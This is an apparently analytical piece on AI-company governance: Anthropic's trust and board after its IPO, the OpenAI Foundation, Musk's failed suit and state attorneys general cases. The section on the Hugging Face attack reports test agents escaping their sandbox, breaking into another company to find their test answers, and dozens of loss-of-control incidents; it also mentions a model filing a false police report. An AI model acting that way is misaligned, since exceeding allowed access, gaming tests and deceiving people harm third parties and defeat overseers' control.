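The three directors not chosen by the trustees are elected by general vote, so the founders can fill all three seats. Wise (2026) observes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that no combination of public shareholders can outvote them. Until the offering, holders of preferred shares elected one director, a right Anthropic created in 2023 to give investors a voice on the board. The offering and a private sale alongside it raised about $117 billion for the company after costs, but the investors who supplied the money cannot elect any director unless the founders agree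 or are deadlocked.

The offering therefore gave the founders more power mainly at the investors' expense. The trustees kept their four seats, although Zinner notes that one seat requires additional approval. Without that approval, the trustees could fill only three of the seven seats, less than a majority.

Investors without votes can still put pressure on a company by selling their shares. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Anthropic will spend its first years on the market asking shareholders for patience while it loses billions of dollars. If they sell, the lower share price would make raising money more expensive for Anthropic and reduce the value of its employees' shares.

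Amazon held 14.6% of the stock after the offering and Google 13.4%, both without a general vote. But Google and other suppliers that own shares can also influence Anthropic through contracts that govern when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to press the company. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in 2023 either, yet it greatly influenced the outcome.

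The founders' majority of the general vote is temporary. KSL reports that once most of the founders have left, the Class F share will disappear and the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. In any one year, shareholders could then replace only some of the directors they elect. Mowshowitz expects the trustees to run Anthropic from that point, since they would still choose most of the board and the founders would no longer have their majority.

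### Who can change or end the trust

The trustees' position depends on how hard it is to take their powers away. In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to make major changes to the trust:

- the trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change;
- the trustees and Anthropic's directors could agree on one, until the trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board;
- a supermajority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

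Anthropic described the power of a shareholder supermajority as a "failsafe". It said the required majority would rise as the trustees gained seats, but did not give percentages at the time. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* draws on the charter, later obtained from Delaware, which contains the voting thresholds. The paper found nothing alarming in the charter, but all the earlier concerns still stood in some form.

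Anthropic's September 2026 charter seemed to protect the trustees more firmly. According to loops, it had no clause that let other shareholders override them. Anthropic could convert the Class T stock into ordinary shares only if the trustees and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. The trust agreement was still unpublished in early October, but loops presumed that it let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

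The public offering changed who could use such a power. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' share of that power presumably comes from their Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters. Outside investors cannot reach even a simple majority of the general vote against the founders, let alone a supermajority.

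The 2023 failsafe protected investors against trustees who misused their position. After the offering, the people best placed to override the trustees are Anthropic's leaders and employees.

#### Replacing a director whom the founders support

Suppose the trustees decide that one of the four directors they elected is too willing to approve risky releases, but the founders want to keep that director. The founders' 50.1% does not count in elections for the trustees' seats. The trustees can ask Anthropic for evidence, remove the director and elect someone else, with extra approval if that seat requires it. The founders would need the employees' support to overrule the trust.

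The trustees cannot remove a founder from one of the other three board seats. But the board appoints the chief executive, so the four directors elected by the trustees could vote to dismiss Dario Amodei from that job even if the other three opposed it, though he would remain a director. The trustees could not order the four to do this, because each director has to make an independent judgment and balance the interests that the PBC statute lists. The trustees could only choose people likely to act if necessary and keep all four seats filled.

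Such a dismissal could lead to a crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023. Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. If Mowshowitz is right, they could also join the founders in overruling the trustees, a formal power OpenAI's staff never had. Many would have shares whose value depended on the result. The trustees would therefore need to win over a large part of the staff before acting, which OpenAI's directors failed to do.

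#### Abolishing the trust

Suppose Anthropic's directors have held back a model for six months, the share price has halved, and investors want to abolish the trust. Amazon and Google cannot vote their Class N shares on the question unless the law requires a vote of that class. They could sell the shares, which would generally become Class A shares once an unrelated buyer owned them. But all the Class A shares together would still carry only 49.9% of the general vote, so the founders could defeat the proposal even if every Class A shareholder voted for it.

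The investors would do better if the founders were divided. If 70% of the Class A votes favoured abolition and the founders were deadlocked, the Class F votes would split in the same proportion, giving the proposal 70% of the general vote. That would easily pass an ordinary resolution, but overruling the trustees would probably require the employees' votes as well. A change to the charter would also normally have to start with the board, and the trustees fill most of its seats.

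The trust is therefore well protected against angry investors as long as the founders support it, but much less protected against the founders if the staff side with them. The registration statement also covers the case where someone with no commitment to the mission gains control of the Class T stock. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Those provisions would be a weak substitute for the trustees, because they allow directors to put safety ahead of profit but don't require it.

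### The argument that the trust is powerless

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that Anthropic might be receiving credit for a safeguard that did not work. Shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trustees could do anything the shareholders disliked.

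The trust has power even though it can be overridden, because the trustees can change the board's majority unless someone organises enough votes to stop them. Some way to remove them is also reasonable, since trustees can make serious mistakes or lose sight of their purpose. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's has an independent board that its former owner, Unilever, could not easily remove. The legal scholar Fried told Fortune (2026) that its members "could do whatever they wanted", however much damage they did to Unilever, and called the arrangement "ill-considered". Anthropic gave a similar reason for its failsafe, saying that people rarely get a design like this right on the first attempt.

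Who can use the override matters more. Investors would be a poor choice, because Anthropic created the trust partly to resist their pressure, and the offering has largely excluded them. But the founders include the executives whom the trustees' directors supervise. The present design is fairly strong if the main danger is that investors will push Anthropic to take risks for profit, but it is weakest if the main danger is that the founders themselves will come to believe they must take those risks to stay ahead.

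The complaint about secrecy was justified for more than three years. As late as 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that undisclosed terms governed the trust. Even careful readers could not be sure how much power the trustees had. The article described them as able to block important decisions, but loops had found only a right to advance notice in the charter, and Popular AI reports that, according to the registration statement, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

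The offering lets investors and the public read about the founders' vote, the trustees' seats and how trustees choose their successors. The registration statement includes this information because investors need it to judge the shares, but it also helps anyone who wants to know whether the trust works.

The trustees have not openly opposed the company, but Anthropic could reply that it never expected them to interfere in ordinary business. In 2023 it said the trust would deal mainly with long-range issues, such as whether leaders had good reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to release them first. Kahn adds that the trustees advise executives on major decisions, particularly those involving AI's risks and its effects on society. Private advice could delay a model or change the terms of its release without a public dispute. Directors might also avoid reckless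 decisions because they know the trustees can remove them.

This is a fair reply, but an outsider would see much the same thing if the trustees had no influence at all. Their visible record is mixed. They appointed experienced directors from outside the company, but left a seat empty for months in the year Anthropic prepared its offering. During that time Anthropic moved to give its founders a lasting majority of the general vote. Directors chosen by the trustees held half the filled board seats and did not prevent it. They may have thought the founders would protect the mission better than public shareholders would, but the change also strengthened the executives the trustees are supposed to hold to account.

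The trustees can elect most of Anthropic's board, so calling them "powerless" overstates the case. Still, there is little public evidence that they would use that power against the founders, or that they would win if they did.

### How the trust compares with the OpenAI Foundation

Both companies have a body that chooses directors for the sake of a mission, but the two bodies have different strengths.

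| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment of directors | Appoints all of the company's directors | Elects four of seven |
| Veto over releases | Its Safety and Security Committee can order a halt | None |
| Money | Held 26% of the company when the recapitalization closed | No claim on profits |
| Public supervision | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | No attorney general supervises it as a charity |

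The OpenAI Foundation has more power over board appointments than Anthropic's trust, and OpenAI's executives and staff have no formal vote to overrule it. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so to use that power against the board they would have to remove themselves or their colleagues. Anthropic's trustees are separate from the board and can judge its directors without judging their own work, which makes their smaller power easier to use.

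OpenAI has the stronger safeguard at the moment of release, because its committee can order a halt. Anthropic's directors could also refuse to release a dangerous model, but unlike OpenAI's directors, they would have to balance safety against the shareholders' interests. If they released it, the trustees could object and later replace the directors they had elected, but the model might already have caused harm by then.

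The trust is better placed than the foundation when safety costs money, because a delay would reduce the foundation's wealth, while Anthropic's trustees would lose nothing if the company's value fell. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which will make donations and may help people whom AI has harmed. The fund is separate from the trust, which is sensible because trustees who had to protect a large charitable fund would have the same reason as the foundation to want a high share price.

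The largest difference is in public supervision. Two attorneys general supervise the foundation because it is a charity. Anthropic's trust relies on a Delaware statute for non-charitable purpose trusts, and its purpose includes returns for private shareholders. Attorneys general therefore have no charity to supervise at Anthropic, though they could still sue it, like any company, for breaking consumer or other laws.

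The trust agreement instead lets the company enforce the trust, along with groups of shareholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. The trustees oversee the company and might limit shareholders' profits, so the company or these shareholders might sue if the trustees were too cautious, but would have much less reason to sue if the trustees were too lenient.

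## Suits by donors and shareholders

An attorney general may decide not to sue OpenAI, and no attorney general supervises Anthropic as a charity. Anyone else who wants a court to hold either company to its mission must first show standing. Charity law gives standing to a few insiders and, in California at least, to some donors. Shareholders of a PBC need a minimum stake to have standing.

### Who can sue over a charity

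In Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, the federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers began her analysis of the rules for charities with *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, a 1964 California case (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Until *Holt*, only the state's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. Some of the college's trustees sued over its direction, and California's supreme court allowed the case because they had a "sufficient special interest" in the trust. The court wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by the public, but trustees are few and already responsible for the charity's affairs.

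The same reasoning should let a director of the OpenAI Foundation sue the other directors. That matters most for Kolter and Christiano, who sit only on the foundation's board. Either could ask a judge to stop the other nine from neglecting the mission. OpenAI might object that its nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, but Gonzalez Rogers rejected a similar objection in Musk's case because the charity had gathered its assets in California and mainly operated there.

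A director who leaves the board may lose the right to sue. Section 5233 of the California Corporations Code lets the attorney general sue over self-dealing, meaning transactions in which a charity's director has a material financial interest. The charity, its members and its current directors and officers can sue only if they bring the attorney general into the case. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that Musk and Shivon Zilis, who had both left OpenAI's board, could not sue under this section.

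The law on suits by donors is less settled. The traditional view was that donors have no more say over their gifts than anyone else. The Restatement of Trusts, a summary of American law that judges often follow, excluded donors from those who could sue in its 1959 edition but included them in 2012. A California appeals court had already let a donor sue in 2005 over a surgery professorship at the University of California, Los Angeles, which the donor had funded on conditions that the university allegedly failed to meet. Someone who gives to a charity's general funds has a much weaker claim, because such a gift creates no separate trust to enforce.

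Members of the public, who have no standing of their own, can ask the attorney general for relator status, which is permission to sue in the state's name. Musk and Zilis asked for it and had received no answer by March 2025. In April, Bonta declined to join their suit. People without standing can still offer a court their views, as twelve former OpenAI employees did in a brief the same month.

### Shareholders of a public benefit corporation

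Section 367 of Delaware's General Corporation Law limits who can sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance interests. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they must own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million of its stock, whichever is less.

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each. At that price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. One wealthy investor could easily hold that many, and so could 1,000 people who each bought 25 shares for $2,075. If the price halved, a $2 million holding would require about 48,200 shares.

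OpenAI Group PBC is not listed, so its shareholders need the full 2% of its stock to sue. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) gives a valuation of about $852 billion, which makes 2% worth roughly $17 billion. Few holders apart from the foundation and Microsoft could reach that threshold alone. OpenAI's public offering would reduce the requirement to $2 million of stock, which a campaign group could realistically raise.

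Shareholders would still find it hard to win. Directors could rely on the same safe harbour that defeated the MPower shareholders. A suit over harm to the company also normally belongs to the company, so shareholders must first ask the board to bring it or show why asking would be pointless. They must also have owned shares at the time of the decision, so a group that bought stock after a dangerous release could not sue over it on the company's behalf.

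Even a successful suit might achieve little. Directors without a conflict of interest would probably pay no damages, and a judge who found that they had ignored the public benefit might simply order them to consider it, after which they could reach the same decision. Most investors also have little reason to spend money on a suit that could reduce their profits.

A shareholder of OpenAI might have a better claim on safety, because the PBC's charter bars directors from considering profit when they decide safety issues. A director who voted for a release to meet a revenue target would break a clear rule, though the shareholder would need evidence of the motive. Section 367 restricts suits over directors' duty to balance competing interests, so it might not apply to a rule that forbids balancing.

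### Musk's charitable trust claim

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $5 million a quarter in the early years and $12.7 million for office rent. He left the board in February 2018. In August 2024, about a year and a half after founding xAI, he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court. He later added Microsoft as a defendant, accusing it of helping them.

Musk's main claim was that his gifts to OpenAI had created a charitable trust, which requires property, a charitable purpose and a donor who intends to create the trust. He argued that he had given the money on the terms that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source, meaning freely available for others to use and modify. OpenAI replied that he had made an ordinary gift to support its general work.

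No signed agreement settled the matter, so Musk relied largely on emails. In September 2017 he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the other founders made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Altman answered, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" But Musk also considered a for-profit structure and proposed that OpenAI attach itself to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow".

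In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. She called it a "toss-up" whether a trust existed, which was not enough for an emergency order. But she thought the public would suffer irreparable harm if a charity used tax-subsidised donations to turn itself into a business. Fortune (2025) reported that she seemed inclined to stop the conversion if Musk could prove that the trust existed, and she offered him an early trial. Two months later she dismissed his claims for breach of fiduciary duty but let those for fraud and unjust enrichment continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Dodge Musk's Fraud Claims in Restructuring Suit* (2025).

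OpenAI (2025) then asked her to decide the case without a trial, arguing that Musk had neither standing nor a trust to enforce. Musk had donated much of the money through donor-advised funds, accounts whose managers legally own the money but usually follow the donor's advice about which charity should receive it. OpenAI argued, among other things, that he had given up any interest in the money when it entered these accounts.

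Gonzalez Rogers disagreed in January 2026. The funds had paid OpenAI on Musk's advice, and she saw no reason why using an intermediary should prevent a donor from enforcing the terms of a gift. She ruled that he had standing both as the creator of the alleged trust and through his special interest in its purpose. The ruling did not establish that a trust existed. She left two disputed facts for trial: whether Musk had attached his two terms and whether he had sued in time.

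The order also quoted private notes that Brockman wrote in November 2017, after he and Altman had reassured Musk. He wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that if they became a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". The notes were most useful for proving fraud, but Musk dropped his fraud claims three days before the trial, according to *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (Mealey's, 2026). His remaining claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, the claim that the defendants had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense.

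Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. He also asked that OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the OpenAI Foundation, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). His expert witness traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, about 3,500 times what he had given. OpenAI called these remedies a "legal ambush" and complained that he had proposed them too late, Fortune (2026) reported.

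#### The trial and the time limit

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Nine jurors advised Gonzalez Rogers, who would make the final decision. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had wanted control of the company, left when he could not get it, and sued after starting a competitor. The judge repeatedly kept out evidence about AI safety, so the trial did not test whether OpenAI's conduct had made its technology more dangerous.

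The result depended on when Musk discovered the breach of trust, or should have. He had three years to sue, so his claim was too late if that date fell before August 2021. He said he had not understood the breach until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023. That deal let Microsoft collect up to $60 billion, a limit that would grow by 20% a year from 2025 and exceed $370 billion after ten increases. Musk's side argued that the deal had in effect removed the profit cap.

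OpenAI could point to earlier dates. Altman had sent Musk proposed terms for the capped-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." Musk could fairly reply that he did not know everything. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told him that OpenAI had moved substantially all of the nonprofit's assets into the business, or that investors could receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit got a share of the surplus. But Musk already believed that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI, which gave him good reason to investigate.

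On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jurors unanimously found that both claims had been filed too late. Their verdict does not clear OpenAI of wrongdoing. Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the case against Microsoft too. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding was "not a technical decision", according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk called it a "calendar technicality". The time limit serves a purpose here, because a court could have unwound OpenAI's business far more easily in 2020 than after investors had put in many billions of dollars.

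The jurors answered only the first question on their form, so no court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI breached it, or whether his attempts to hire away its staff should have counted against him. Gonzalez Rogers had set aside a group of antitrust claims and OpenAI's claims against Musk for a later stage.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the judge suggested Musk would struggle, because the timing was a question of fact and appeals courts rarely overturn such findings. An appeal could also reopen the dispute over his standing. For now, the ruling on standing is one trial judge's reading of California law, which other courts need not follow.

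### Directors with stakes in OpenAI's partners

The trial also revealed that OpenAI's leaders owned stakes in several of its business partners. Law360 reports evidence that Altman's stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI were worth more than $1.65 billion. The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, puts his total above $2 billion across about nine companies and identifies other directors with similar interests.

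| Company | Dealings with OpenAI | Who has an interest |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, a chip maker | A $20 billion contract, signed about two months after the California memorandum | Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares |
| Helion Energy, a fusion company | Talks about buying power | Altman owns a stake worth about $1.7 billion |
| Sierra, an AI software company | A "Frontier Partner" of OpenAI | Taylor is its chief executive |

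The report card calls this "a pattern of self-dealing", but such deals are lawful if they meet the usual conditions on disclosure, price and approval. Cerebras may also have been the best supplier available. The jury did not decide whether any of these deals met those conditions.

OpenAI's 2019 voting rules covered directors' stakes in its own partnership. A director who owns shares in a supplier such as Cerebras has a different conflict, because he gains when OpenAI pays more for chips. Directors with such conflicts usually recuse themselves from the decision, which works best when most of the board has no similar interests. If Altman and D'Angelo recused themselves from the Cerebras contract, the remaining directors included Taylor, whose own company also deals with OpenAI. D'Angelo's stake is a particular concern because he also sits on the SSC, whose members must be willing to overrule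 managers.

If the PBC overpaid, the claim would probably belong to the PBC, and a shareholder might bring it on its behalf. That shareholder would not need the stake that section 367 requires, because the claim would concern the directors' loyalty rather than how they balanced competing interests. A court would also examine a conflicted deal more closely than an honest judgment about safety. Shareholders can therefore challenge self-dealing by directors more easily than neglect of the mission.

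Public officials responded sooner. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the House Oversight Committee opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI's public offering. Their inquiries could force OpenAI to disclose more about who approved these contracts, but the commission's job is to protect investors, not the charity's mission.

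### Should more people be able to sue?

Attorneys general have few staff for charity work and may not want to confront a large local employer. The California court in *Holt* found "no rule or policy against supplementing the Attorney General's power". Musk could afford to litigate for years against one of the world's most valuable companies, which few charity regulators would attempt.

Although his suit failed, it made public Brockman's notes, the size of the profit cap, the directors' outside investments and Kolter's testimony about the SSC. Bonta and Jennings had reviewed the restructuring for about a year, largely in private, but the trial let outsiders see some of the evidence themselves.

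The same case shows why courts are wary of private plaintiffs. Musk owned xAI, a direct competitor of OpenAI that had given up its own public purpose three months before he sued. Gonzalez Rogers remarked that he had weakened his claim of irreparable harm by bidding for the nonprofit while asking her to stop its conversion. Musk asked that any money go to OpenAI's charity, but xAI would still have benefited if OpenAI had lost its leaders and its corporate structure.

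A donor's terms can also conflict with the mission. Musk wanted the court to require OpenAI to open-source its models. But if a model could help people carry out cyberattacks, the foundation might reasonably decide that keeping it closed would be safer for humanity. A judge who enforced Musk's terms would have been protecting one donor's 2015 view of the mission, formed when nobody knew what such models could do.

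The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit governance rules. Time limits are part of the difficulty. Because OpenAI changed gradually, a donor might have had too little evidence to sue early but risked losing the right to sue by waiting for clear proof. The attorney general has longer, because section 12596 of the California Government Code allows ten years for a suit to enforce a charitable trust.

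Relator status can add private money and effort without letting every rival sue. An attorney general could refuse a competitor but authorise a civic group with no business interest in the result. For the OpenAI Foundation, this would be safer than giving every donor standing. It would not help if the attorney general wanted to avoid the dispute altogether, because the group would need that same official's permission to sue.

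## Attorneys general and regulators acting against unsafe conduct

An attorney general has two separate powers over a company like OpenAI. One is to supervise the charity that controls it, protecting the charity's purpose and property, and the other is to police how any business treats the public. For example, the attorney general can sue a nonprofit hospital under charity law if it sells a building to a director's cousin for half its value. The attorney general can also sue the hospital for advertising a treatment that it knows does not work, and its charitable purpose is no defence.

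Bonta used the first power in 2025, when he negotiated the terms of OpenAI's recapitalization. He used the second in November 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked another company. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction.

### Two California laws that apply to any business

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and any one of the three is enough. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, and fraudulent if it is likely to mislead the public. A court can find a practice unfair even if no other law forbids it. If a developer told customers that it tested dangerous models in a sealed environment when it knew the environment leaked, the attorney general could call that fraudulent even if no law required a sealed environment.

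The attorney general does not have to show that anyone lost money, but private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property themselves, which keeps most members of the public out of court here too.

A public nuisance is something that harms or obstructs a whole community or many people, such as a polluted river. California officials have extended the idea to dangerous products. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint for homes, and they later settled for $305 million. The usual remedy is abatement, in which a judge orders the defendant to remove the danger or pay for its removal. Abatement works better for a continuing danger than for a single past event, so Bonta needs to show that OpenAI's way of testing models still puts many people at risk.

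### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models, agents running on those models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face concluded the agents were looking for the answers to their own test. California says about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

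The known damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, but no other models, datasets or applications that its customers use. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

In August OpenAI said it would develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). No court had ordered this, but official pressure may have contributed, since 15 states had already demanded an explanation in a letter announced in the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

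### California's lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, on 30 September. On 16 November he sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. No court has yet ruled on his allegations. In the California Attorney General's complaint, the main ones are that OpenAI:

- removed safeguards from its models during experiments, although it knew they could behave destructively and deceptively;
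- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped;
- assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, which was untrue;
- put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The larger number is fairly strong evidence because it came from OpenAI itself, and the company did not dispute it in its statement to reporters. But it is little help in judging how serious the incidents were. Bonta described them as involving "access to third-party networks and websites", according to Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026), which quotes CNBC. That description could cover anything from an agent opening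 a web page it should not have seen to a serious break-in.

Bonta says he cannot tell which, because OpenAI obstructed his investigation. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI replied that it had engaged "constructively" with his office, published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can publish a great deal about one incident while withholding the details of dozens of others. The lawsuit should help to settle the matter, because Bonta can now demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can resolve any disputes.

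OpenAI's main objection is that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI developer has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits brought the same month against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, gives this objection some support. The nonprofits say, for example, that one of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Even if all developers share the problem, that does not excuse handling it carelessly. But it does mean that Bonta needs evidence about OpenAI's own choices, such as the warnings it allegedly missed, because the agents' escape alone does not prove that OpenAI was reckless.

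The nonprofits' suit also shows that a developer's legal form matters little under this law. Of the five developers they sued, two have a public purpose in their charters and three are ordinary businesses.

### What the penalties could come to

Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a very small sum for OpenAI.

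The total depends far more on how the judge counts violations than on the $2,500 rate.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Most that two defendants could owe |
|---|---|---|
| An incident that OpenAI disclosed publicly | 27 | $135,000 |
| An incident that it admitted to Bonta's office | 80 | $400,000 |
| An agent that took part in the July attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| A customer whom OpenAI misled about safety (invented number) | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

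California courts have accepted very large numbers of violations in deception cases. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the trial judge had counted misleading communications separately, and about 240,000 violations still stood after the appeal. Bonta's claim that OpenAI misled the public could therefore cost OpenAI much more than his claim that it tested models carelessly. However, the judge would have to consider how serious and persistent the violations were, and could set a penalty well below the maximum.

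Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. That sum is hard to estimate, because testing a model earns nothing directly. He would have to show how much of OpenAI's later profit depended on the unsafe tests.

The court orders he is seeking could matter more than the money. A judge could, for example, require OpenAI to test its most dangerous models on computers with no route to the internet, or to have staff watch each test as it runs. Either order would slow research, and a delay of even a few weeks could cost OpenAI far more than $400,000. If the company disobeyed, the judge could hold it in contempt. But judges are not experts in AI testing and may hesitate to design a safety programme themselves. The state may be more likely to get such an order through a settlement in which OpenAI agrees to specific measures.

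### Why Bonta relied on consumer law

The California memorandum of 2025 contains safety promises that no other developer has made to Bonta, but it was poorly suited to this case. Its safety clauses mostly determine who at OpenAI makes decisions and what they may consider. To prove a breach, he might have to show that directors thought about profit when they approved the tests, or that OpenAI denied the SSC its promised authority. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can win by showing that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, whatever its directors had in mind. The law also provides for penalties, which the memorandum does not, and applies directly to the PBC, which did not sign the memorandum.

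If a court held that careless testing of dangerous models was an unfair practice or created a public nuisance, Google and Anthropic would also have to take the ruling seriously, whereas a ruling on the memorandum would affect only OpenAI.

The memorandum should at least have made it easier for Bonta to get information, but regular meetings with senior staff evidently did not give his office the details it wanted. He said in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. He still had to issue subpoenas, and then accused OpenAI of stonewalling.

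### Suing the foundation as well as the company

The attack came from the PBC's research systems, so Bonta could have sued the PBC alone. Naming the foundation as well doubles the maximum penalty for each violation they both committed. More importantly, it means a court order could bind the foundation, which appoints the PBC's directors and houses the SSC. As a defendant, the foundation must also answer demands for evidence. Bonta could ask what the SSC knew about the earlier escapes and whether it tried to stop the tests. If the answers showed that the directors had neglected the mission, he could use them in a later case under charity law.

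The foundation has a reasonable defence. Controlling a subsidiary does not normally make a parent organisation liable for what the subsidiary does, so the state will need to show that the foundation itself took part. In the introduction to the complaint, Bonta refers to both defendants together as "OpenAI" and does not separate their roles. His best argument may be that the foundation is partly responsible for how the PBC tests its models because the SSC has authority over how OpenAI develops them.

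Under that argument, a charity that closely supervises its business would face more legal risk than one that leaves it alone, so cautious lawyers might advise charities to leave their businesses alone. Any penalty the foundation paid would also come from charitable assets, so money meant to benefit humanity would go to the state. A court could reduce both problems by imposing penalties mainly on the PBC and ordering the foundation to supervise it more closely.

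### Other states

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its 83-page complaint accuses OpenAI's public benefit corporation and Altman of ignoring safety warnings and putting children at risk (SiliconANGLE, *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Within two weeks, 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company together. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that New York's subpoena demanded records on advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and older users, and internal policies. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

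On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

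The eight states used the same lawyers and their complaints share long identical passages, so fewer offices reached this view independently than the number of suits suggests. But OpenAI now has to defend similar claims in nine state courts, including Florida's. A loss in one could encourage other states to sue.

These are more typical consumer cases than California's, because people used a product and were allegedly harmed after the company told them it was safe. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the July attack, so a law against deceiving consumers fits that incident less well. Iowa addressed this by adding a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of agents.

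A state can bring claims like these against a company of any legal form. OpenAI's form is unusually relevant to the October suits because the states count its nonprofit status among the measures that created a false appearance of safety. Under consumer law, a company that attracts customers by advertising its charitable control may have to show that the control is real, and the state can sue without proving that any director breached a duty to the charity. The states would still need to persuade a court that the nonprofit's role was misleading, which may be difficult while the foundation appoints the PBC's board and its committee can halt a release.

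Two more states opened inquiries after the Hugging Face attack. In August, Alabama issued a subpoena that defines "OpenAI" to include the foundation and the board members of every OpenAI entity it lists (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's Department of Justice had served its own subpoena by early November, a year after it cleared the recapitalization.

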